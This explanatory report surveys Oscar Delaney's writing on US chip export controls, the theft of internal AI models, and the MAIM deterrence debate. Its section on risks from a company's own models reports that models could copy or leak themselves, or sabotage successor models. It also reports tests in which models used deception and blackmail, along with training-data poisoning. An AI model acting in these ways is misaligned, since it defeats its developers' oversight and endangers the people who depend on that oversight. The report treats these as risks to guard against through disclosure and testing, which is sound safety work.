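# Oscar Delaney's Views on US Chip Export Controls Toward China

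## Oscar Delaney's work and the US chip rules

Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, and writes on the geopolitics of advanced AI. He previously worked in biosecurity policy and quantitative trading, according to his biography at the online magazine AI Frontiers. US chip export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Delaney rarely writes about the controls themselves, but treats them as a premise, counting them among the reasons to think the United States can stay ahead of China in AI. He focuses mostly on how it could lose that lead, above all if China stole AI models that American companies have built but not released.

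Delaney is most likely an associate researcher at IAPS. IAPS gave him that title when it reprinted *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a memo he wrote in December 2025, but its staff page lists him as a "research assistant", which is more junior. He studied maths, genetics and philosophy at the University of Queensland. His internships included one in the Australian government and one in the UK on screening policy for DNA synthesis.

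Five of his signed pieces bear on competition between the United States and China:

- Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, urge the US government to help AI companies protect their internal models, meaning models that a company has built and uses but has not released. Christopher Covino is a senior policy advisor. The article appeared in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, in the first half of 2025.
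- *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), which Delaney wrote with Ashwin Acharya, takes up the risks that such models pose.
- AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), from 28 August, makes the case for more government insight into internal models and better protection of them.
- Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviews the argument that states will sabotage each other's attempts to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He posted it on 9 December on his newsletter, AGI Strategy.
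- With Peter Wildeford he also wrote a criticism of that argument, whose usual name is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to them.

The Cipher Brief article mentions export controls three times. First, Covino and Delaney cite experts' estimates that Chinese AI is only 7 to 10 months behind, but say that heavy US investment and "the compounding effects of semiconductor export controls" are reasons to think the United States can hold or even widen its lead. Later they warn that Chinese developers could get around the controls by exploiting stolen models. They also ask the new administration to consider requirements like those in "previously proposed export control rules", apparently the AI diffusion framework of January 2025, which required companies to secure models that they stored or trained overseas. This request is the closest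 Delaney comes in these articles to making a recommendation about export controls.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* mentions export controls in one clause. The controls aim to keep adversaries from getting the hardware needed to train a leading model, which may make stealing a finished American model more attractive than building one. The deterrence memo lists export controls in an endnote, with sanctions and proxy wars, as a way for states to apply pressure without attacking AI projects. Its main text mentions China's "compute disadvantage" (compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models), but Delaney does not attribute that disadvantage to the controls.

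Delaney has said roughly what he thinks the controls achieve, but very little about how they should be designed. The two articles and the memo's main argument do not settle which chips China should be able to buy or how hard Washington should pursue smugglers. Other people at IAPS have written a good deal about these questions. IAPS's *Research and News* list includes work on smuggling, on verifying where chips are and on a successor to the diffusion framework. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for IAPS and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Delaney's employment at IAPS is not evidence that he agrees with the recommendations in this work.

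### How the controls work

Developers train and run a large AI model by spreading the calculations over many processors at once. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis of the December 2024 rules, reports that a state-of-the-art AI data centre at the time might hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, and that industry leaders were talking openly about a million or more. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that companies want more compute because it lets them train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

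Feith estimated that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main designer of such chips, and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He attributed a significant part of the gap to US and allied export controls. This supports the premise in Delaney's work, but a country's compute also depends on how many chips it can make or buy. Feith argued that China struggles with quantity as well.

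The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items with both civilian and military uses, defined by their technical features. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. A sale may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who will use it or what they will use it for.

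Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also apply to products made abroad with US technology, even if they never enter the United States. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, because TSMC's factories relied on American machines.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which judges the application under a policy it has already announced. For advanced chips bound for China, that policy has usually been a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. People often call this a ban, and in practice it mostly works as one, but BIS confirmed in October 2023 that the presumption still allows it to consider and approve applications case by case. For some buyers, BIS has instead used a presumption of approval.

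In spring 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. By August BIS had used its discretion over licences to approve sales, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Covino and Delaney count on the controls to preserve an American lead, so they are relying on a series of licensing decisions as well as on the regulations.

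BIS also has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so enforcement depends heavily on how carefully companies check their customers. The law holds an exporter responsible mainly for what it knew about the end use, which limits its liability when a buyer lies.

The United States has separate controls on chipmaking equipment because a ban on chips alone would leave China free to buy the machines and make the chips itself. Equipment is harder to classify than chips. BIS can compare a chip's specifications with a threshold, but many machines that help make the most advanced chips also make older ones, and the United States has wanted to keep selling them for that second purpose. BIS therefore applies countrywide restrictions to tools that are useful only for advanced chips, but restricts dual-purpose tools only for particular factories and uses. The second kind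 of restriction can be evaded, and industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and other Chinese firms had continued to get American equipment through shell companies and partners.

The United States cannot make the equipment controls work alone either, because Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the equipment chip factories need. The Biden administration negotiated with both governments to align their rules with its own. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Those figures exclude sales through third countries.

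### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

Until 2022 the United States mostly restricted named Chinese firms, especially Huawei. The rule that BIS published on 13 October 2022 went further and controlled whole classes of advanced chips and equipment for making them. It covered Nvidia's two best AI chips of the time, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay under the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800, which the first version of the controls allowed, for its language model. DeepSeek's success is Covino and Delaney's main example of Chinese progress, and they cite it as proof of how fragile the American lead is.

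BIS closed that gap on 25 October 2023 by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which made the slower link irrelevant. It also extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so that a Chinese firm could not buy through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory, and is better suited to running finished models than to training them.

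The next round of controls, which BIS announced on 2 December 2024 and published on 5 December, mainly targeted memory. AI chips are idle much of the time if data reach them too slowly, so every leading design includes high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for it. BIS restricted sales to China of all but the older kinds, and used the foreign direct product rule to apply the restrictions to the two Korean firms. In the same package, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended US authority over foreign chipmaking equipment, so that a machine could fall under the rules because it contained a single chip made with American tools. Countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt.

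The AI diffusion framework followed on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted the world into three tiers of access to US AI chips, with China in the lowest, and controlled exports of the model weights of the most advanced closed models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, but the text stayed in the regulations. For the next eighteen months BIS declined to enforce it, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

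The US loosened its rules in January 2026, when new licensing terms again made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, found the signals from Washington mixed, because Congress was also moving to restrict Chinese use of American chips through the cloud. The new terms had little immediate effect. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the Senate the week before that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thought Beijing preferred to build up its own suppliers, even if that meant shortages. All five of Delaney's pieces predate the January policy, so when he and Covino credit the controls with helping to preserve the lead, they mean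 stricter rules for chips of this class.

The latest rule deals with remote access, which means using chips in another country by renting them through a cloud service. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent a chip in Malaysia that it was barred from buying. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one supplier of remote access, Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that sold Chinese customers computing time on chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Megaspeed is also under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

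BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register four days later. In the release, BIS uses the term "super intelligence" chips for the same advanced AI chips as before, and the phrase is unrelated to ASI in Delaney's sense. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. One H100 has about 15,800 units by Nvidia's published specifications, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the chips in a modern AI data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers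 have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

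BIS used the same rule to remove most of the diffusion framework from the regulations, including the export classification for model weights. Covino and Delaney had asked the new administration to work with industry on security requirements for models held abroad, based on the earlier rules. If they meant the diffusion framework, most of the rules they wanted to build on have now been removed.

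## How stolen models could undo the advantage from chip controls

Covino and Delaney's argument in The Cipher Brief has four steps:

1. Export controls limit the compute available to China.
2. The effect of that limit compounds over time.
3. Together with heavy American investment, the controls could let the United States hold or widen its lead of 7 to 10 months.
4. China could take over that lead by stealing internal models, and American companies cannot protect them without the government's help.

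Covino and Delaney argue for the fourth step and assume the other three, which they cover in two sentences. They give no figure for Chinese compute and do not explain what they mean by compounding. They may mean that developers use today's models to help build the next ones, so a country short of chips falls behind first in models and then in the research those models would have sped up.

Covino and Delaney support the fourth step with evidence that China has the motive and the means to steal internal models. These models will probably be good at software engineering and scientific research, so a stolen one could strengthen Chinese cyber operations and help Chinese developers build their own next generation. The security firm CrowdStrike found that China-related hacking activity rose 150% in 2024, and Chinese operations have breached Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications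 companies. Covino and Delaney add that, according to some experts, commercial security products cannot currently protect an internet-connected system against a nation state.

These breaches show that Chinese hackers can get into well-defended organisations, but nobody stole a leading AI model in any of them. The closest cases involve other secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of how the company designs its models. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, reported in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that he had since been convicted and that much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips.

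Covino and Delaney also argue that theft would weaken the chip controls because a Chinese company could distill a stolen American model into a smaller one, which they call "take and transfer". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek had already used it to pass the reasoning abilities of its R1 model to smaller ones. A company that did this with a stolen model would not need the chips to train the original, and would need fewer chips to run the smaller one.

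### How well companies protect internal models

Internal models are a separate target because companies use them for some time before releasing them. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney write that this period lasts months for the most powerful systems. In AI Frontiers, they gave the example of an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was still months from release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give a range of "weeks or months" and cite Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that the company had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

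Acharya and Delaney think the gap between internal and public models could grow. A company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell that model to competitors, and it may never release some systems. A country that steals only released models would stay what they call a "fast follower", because the company would already be using something better.

Acharya and Delaney judge current security "likely insufficient" against nation states. Part of their evidence in AI Frontiers is that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2 of a security scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Level 1 is enough to deter hobby hackers, while level 5 should hold against the most capable attackers in the world and includes measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. They concede that outsiders cannot tell exactly where each company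 stands. One company's description from 2025 is also thin evidence about the industry in late 2026. They also mention a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025, which suggests that carelessness can be as much of a problem as espionage.

They do not expect competition to fix this. Level 5 would cost more than any single company could afford, and isolated networks would slow its researchers while rivals pressed ahead. Some of the work, such as fixing bugs in widely used open-source software, benefits the whole industry, so each company would rather let another pay for it. Good security also takes a long time to build, so a company that waits until its first serious breach may start too late.

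So most of their recommendations are for the government. Covino and Delaney want intelligence agencies to look for foreign attempts to steal from AI developers and warn the companies quickly. They also want security agencies to publish detailed voluntary guidelines for protecting internal models, and the president to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency responsible for helping it. Acharya and Delaney go further on disclosure. They would require leading companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they plan to secure them. They also suggest that the government start testing models earlier in development, and that security clearances might be appropriate for key staff.

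Companies should learn from the strict practices of nuclear and biological research. They could also give cyber defenders early access to internal models, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Covino and Delaney would like the industry to set up a centre for sharing information about threats. Toner testified that AI companies already share some of this information, but that she had heard privately that their lawyers advise them to limit the sharing for fear of antitrust liability. She asked the Justice Department to make clear that companies may cooperate on defence.

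### An illustration of what one theft would change

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the United States leads China by 8 months in released models, and the best American internal model is 3 months ahead of release. The best American model is then 11 months ahead of the best model China has released. (Chinese companies have internal models too, but the example leaves them out.)

If China steals the internal model, the gap falls from 11 months to zero, and for the next three months China has a better model than any American customer can buy. If it steals the weights of the best released model instead, it is still three months behind. Stealing any leading closed model would therefore erase at least eight months of the gap, so companies have to protect the weights after release as well as before it. Delaney focuses on internal models, whose theft would also erase the other three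 months, or about six weeks if Mythos Preview is typical.

The effect of a single theft also wears off. If the American company keeps up its pace and China learns nothing from the stolen model, the gap grows by a month each month until it is back to 11 months, when Chinese developers reach the stolen model's level by themselves. For the effect to last, China would have to steal again or use the model to speed up its own research. Covino and Delaney worry about the second possibility, which they think could bring China "long-term technological parity". Acharya and Delaney add that China has better energy infrastructure and is willing to build at scale, so a stolen model that could automate research might tip the balance of technological power in its favour.

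How much China could do with the stolen model would depend on its chips. Suppose the American company has enough compute to run 100,000 copies, and China has a tenth as much, enough for 10,000. If each copy does the work of one researcher, the American research effort is still ten times as large, and the American company also has ten times the compute for experiments and training the next model. The controls therefore keep some of their value after a theft.

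Chip controls preserve less of the US advantage when a few copies of a stolen model are enough. Someone looking for weaknesses in one organisation's software may not need 10,000 copies, so a chip shortage gives little protection against the cyber operations that Covino and Delaney describe. China could also distil the stolen model. If the distilled version needed a tenth of the compute per copy, China could run 100,000 copies instead of 10,000. But that version would probably be weaker, and the American company could distil its own model too, which would restore the ten-to-one ratio.

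If chip controls make stealing models more attractive, as Acharya and Delaney suggest, a government that tightens the controls has more reason to spend money on securing models.

### The gap in late 2026

Covino and Delaney's figure of 7 to 10 months dates from early 2025. It was consistent with the record at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used data through December 2025 and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about 8 months behind the frontier.

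The gap is smaller by other measures. Many compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. According to The Decoder, a British institute estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

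*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on when a closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date, but only 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

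Raschka's method generally gives smaller numbers, so comparing 93 days with 7 to 10 months would exaggerate how much of the gap China has closed. By his count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, at about the time of the 7-to-10-month estimates. But the gap fell from 130 days to 64 by the same method, and the British figures fell too. The United States has kept its lead in released models, as Covino and Delaney thought it could, but there is little sign that the lead has grown. None of these estimates covers internal models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

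The gap in compute is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, and its mix of chips from Huawei's chip sales. From this they estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as the Huawei site.

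The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even if Horinger is at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

A comparison of chipmakers also suggests that China has less compute than the US, which two sites alone could not show. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. China's shortage is smaller than this figure implies, because its companies also use American chips that they have smuggled in or rented abroad. Both articles come from Epoch AI and cite export controls as a cause of Huawei's difficulties. This evidence supports the first step of Covino and Delaney's argument better than anything in their own article, although the size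 of Colossus 2 also reflects how much American companies are spending.

The effect seems to compound in data centres, as they argue in their second step. Epoch AI found that the compute of the world's largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100s by early 2028, less than one doubling in over a year. If both trends hold, the world's largest site will by then have 30 to 40 times Horinger's compute.

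The outlook for chips is more mixed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. So the controls may increasingly limit the quality of Chinese chips while China gradually eases its memory shortage.

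### Other ways for China to catch up

If compute alone determined how capable a country's AI is, China's shortage should have left it more than a few months behind. One objection to Covino and Delaney is that Chinese companies catch up without stealing any weights, by doing their own research, using open models and distilling commercially available American models.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer can shorten or skip some stages of its own work this way. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported Chinese companies distilling their models in violation of their terms of service. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

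But Toner thought other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important to China's progress as distillation. Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, and public information does not show how much it helps. She warned against making policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft, because Chinese AI scientists "are genuinely innovative".

Open American models probably matter less than they did. Covino and Delaney noted in 2025 that the Chinese military was already using them. But by December 2026 the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure and about three months behind China's Kimi. Chinese developers who want to reach the frontier have better open models at home.

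One can draw a reply about distillation from Delaney's texts. Companies that distil American models without permission use the services that sell access to those models, and these services do not offer internal models. As distillation narrows the gap in released models, internal models account for a larger share of the remaining lead. If the lead in released models in the example above were 3 months instead of 8, the internal model would account for half of a six-month gap. Toner's priorities also fit with Delaney's. She described model weights as the most important thing for AI companies to protect, and advised Congress against fighting distillation at the expense of addressing other threats.

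This reply supports the case for securing models, but it does little to support the claim that the controls can widen the lead. Better security cannot stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas, and Covino and Delaney do not explain how the controls would hold back competitors who learn to get similar results from less compute. They could answer that China would be even closer, or ahead, without the controls. That may well be true, but the estimates of the gap cannot test it because they only measure the gap with the controls in place.

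## What a US lead means for safety and deterrence

If American companies kept their models secure and stayed ahead, China would have to decide whether it could accept being behind. Delaney's deterrence memo is largely about that decision. It reviews the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), that the threat of sabotage could discourage states from making aggressive bids for dominance through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still retaliate.

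### How likely Delaney thinks sabotage is

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. He gives each a rough probability, assuming that the claims before it are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops ASI and no other country has anything comparable (about 70%).
2. China will then attack American AI projects and delay US AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
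3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

China has reason to fear American ASI because a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems automate AI research, and the leader could turn it into a military advantage. If the United States lost control of its ASI, the system might disempower both countries. But Delaney doubts that even an early ASI could disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and dozens might survive. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to ASI, so China might not see the danger in time.

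The Chinese attacks Delaney considers range from cyberattacks on data centres to missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks the milder ones are much more likely. China might risk an attack because nobody could enforce an American promise to respect Chinese sovereignty once the United States had a decisive advantage. It might hold back for fear of retaliation, or because AI progress is gradual and no single step clearly justifies an attack.

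Delaney thinks the United States would probably give way because avoiding nuclear war matters more to Americans than dominating China. China would probably also accept limits on its own AI development in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or move their AI projects into underground data centres and carry on.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate that MAIM will describe what actually happens. The same numbers imply probabilities for the other outcomes, which he does not work out:

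| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definition of a successful attack, that chance is 42%, the sum of the last two rows. The outcome with a 17% chance is the most dangerous, because China would have done serious damage and the United States would be refusing to stop. The calculation also leaves out a possibility Delaney mentions, that the United States never races because it expects an attack, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve.

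The 25% result is sensitive to his judgements. It would be 39% if each of the three probabilities were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower.

A low estimate fits what Delaney had written earlier in 2025. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state may not know how advanced a rival's AI project is. A state whose data centres are sabotaged can also rebuild them. They also doubted that ASI would bring dominance, since China was only about six months behind and could very likely steal a model.

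Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, replied in AI Frontiers that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do all the research. For example, if full automation made research ten times as fast and China achieved it three months after the United States, the United States would by then have made as much progress as 30 months at the old speed would have brought. They added that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project before it succeeded.

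This answers the comparison with nuclear weapons fairly well but is less convincing on whether China's leaders would order an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, but preparing a cyberattack is a much smaller step than firing missiles at a data centre.

### What the memo says about compute

Delaney writes in the memo that China might see no need to attack if it expected to follow closely behind the US, perhaps by stealing models, but that its compute disadvantage might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. One can infer that chip controls take away one of China's reasons for restraint, though Delaney does not ask in the memo whether they make sabotage more likely.

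On the other hand, Delaney remarks that a shortage of compute might lead Chinese developers to work on new designs that need less of it, and that American ASI could then take China by surprise. The effect on restraint is probably stronger, because he expects China's awareness of AI to grow greatly in the coming years. He also notes that compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, so the data centres that give the United States its advantage are also targets.

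Theft also becomes a more complicated problem, because China has less to fear from an American lead if it can steal American models. Delaney lists policies for people who would rather have MAIM than an American race. One is not to pursue level 5 security, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. Yet he and Acharya had asked the government in AI Frontiers to help companies reach that level. These positions are consistent because he never says in the memo which outcome he prefers. But the large lead and well-protected models that he and Covino wanted would also give China the most reason to attack.

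### Risks from a company's own models

A leading company's internal models could be dangerous even if nobody steals or sabotages them. Acharya and Delaney expect that future models could learn harmful behaviours while the company is using them. A model might run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers, leak itself outside the company, or corrupt the next model while helping to build it. This last risk, which they call "successor sabotage", is especially worrying if AI systems do most of the research, because each model could pass its flaws to the next.

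They gave some early evidence in AI Frontiers. When Anthropic tested 16 leading models, all of them used deception and even blackmail when it helped them achieve their goals. Outsiders could also plant faults. In a 2023 study, researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 "poisoned" examples to its training data. These results show that models can behave badly in tests, but not that any model has escaped or corrupted a successor.

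Acharya and Delaney recommend disclosure and early testing to guard against theft. They also want safety standards that get stricter as models become more capable. The standards would cover internal models as well as products, just as a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has to follow safety rules even if it sells nothing. They warn that without such standards, a serious accident could lead to crippling regulation, as they think happened to American nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

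In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues published a detailed template for this kind of disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to report on risks from internal use, but let the companies decide most of what the reports contain. Under the template, a company would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue that the model was safe to use.

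For misbehaviour by the model itself, the report would cover three things:

- **Means:** how capable the model is, especially at AI research and at hiding its reasoning.
- **Motive:** whether it has misbehaved in use or in "honeypot" tests, which give it a tempting chance to do so.
- **Opportunity:** which systems it can reach, and how closely the company monitors it.

The company would answer similar questions about its employees, but send those answers to regulators confidentially to avoid helping a malicious insider.

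### Whether a lead buys time or provokes conflict

A country that is well ahead in AI can slow down to do safety work and still be ahead afterwards. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* includes a plan to do this, called "burn the lead". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits export controls for part of democracies' advantage in compute, though as a developer it also gains when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

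In Delaney's memo, the extra time for safety comes from a slowdown that the United States and China negotiate. He does not argue that chip controls would provide that time, though one can infer from his premises that a larger American lead would leave more room for caution. He and Acharya recommend using the months before a model's release as an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for what the model can do, but this is a lead over the public, not over China.

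That inference assumes that companies would use the lead to test their models for longer. But American companies also compete with each other, and one that is eight months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, while outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for longer itself, but Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter. If so, companies have not been using the American lead for longer testing.

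Delaney says more to support the view that a lead provokes conflict. He writes that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches ASI first, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Chip controls are supposed to preserve or widen that gap, so they would give China more reason for fear if they worked. Delaney does not draw that conclusion himself. He comes closest in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, where he, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine strategies for advanced AI and write that a larger US lead over China "looks less valuable" in those that try to preserve a balance of power.

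Other writers connect a lead to war more directly. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), analysts since Thucydides have regarded shifts in power as a cause of war. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to ASI also make the race dangerous. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, a state that is losing has a strong reason to fight before the race ends. This is a good reply to people who want a lead because they think ASI will be decisive, but it matters less to those with more modest reasons, such as better cyber defence.

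A US lead could both allow time for safety work and alarm China. If the United States used its lead to slow down and work on safety, the gap would shrink, and China would have less to fear as long as it could tell that the Americans had slowed down. Whether or not one favours MAIM, Delaney recommends research on verification and on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

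### The case for cooperating with China

DeepSeek's R1 model led many Americans to call for a faster race in early 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited DeepSeek as a reason for tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, doubted that China had caught up, but instead of calling for a faster race, they argued that the closer the two countries were, the more sense it made to stop racing.

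They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to go, should run. If both start at the same point, they should agree to cancel the race, giving up the chance at the money to avoid the risk of death.

Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI lead may bring increasing returns. An AI that is 5% better than the rival's might make victory in a war 5% more likely, while one that is 10% better might make it 20% more likely. They argue that evenly matched countries gain least from racing, because a small lead is worth little. This argument is weaker than their footrace argument, because a small early gain could be very valuable if it lets one country reach the larger gains first. Evenly matched countries might therefore have a strong reason to race.

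Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, instead of restricting China's chips. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally, and both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each would need to be confident that nobody had secretly built anything better. Goldstein and Salib think checking this is feasible because the best systems will probably need large, conspicuous facilities. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces until the arrangements broke down over the war in Ukraine.

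In Goldstein and Salib's footrace analogy, the United States might reasonably refuse to cancel the race if chip controls gave it something like the 9.5-mile head start. But they also warn that a country might start a war early if it expected its rival to leap ahead. That risk, which is close to the fear behind MAIM, gives even a clear leader a reason to negotiate.

More recent proposals do not require a joint laboratory. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. AI Futures has a similar plan and suggests tracking chips, possibly through an international registry, to check that neither side is cheating.

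Delaney's main factual disagreement with Goldstein and Salib is about how well the US and China could check on each other. Wildeford and Delaney worry that developers could hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites. They write that stable agreements on AI could make nuclear arms control "look straightforward by comparison". Epoch AI has used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view for large sites above ground, but such images do not show what the chips are doing.

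They also differ over values. Goldstein and Salib think that avoiding domination by China is worth giving up the chance to dominate it. Wildeford and Delaney put more weight on what the United States would lose, including the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They describe an alternative in which the United States protects its AI projects and threatens massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements, and they do not conclude that the United States should take the risk.

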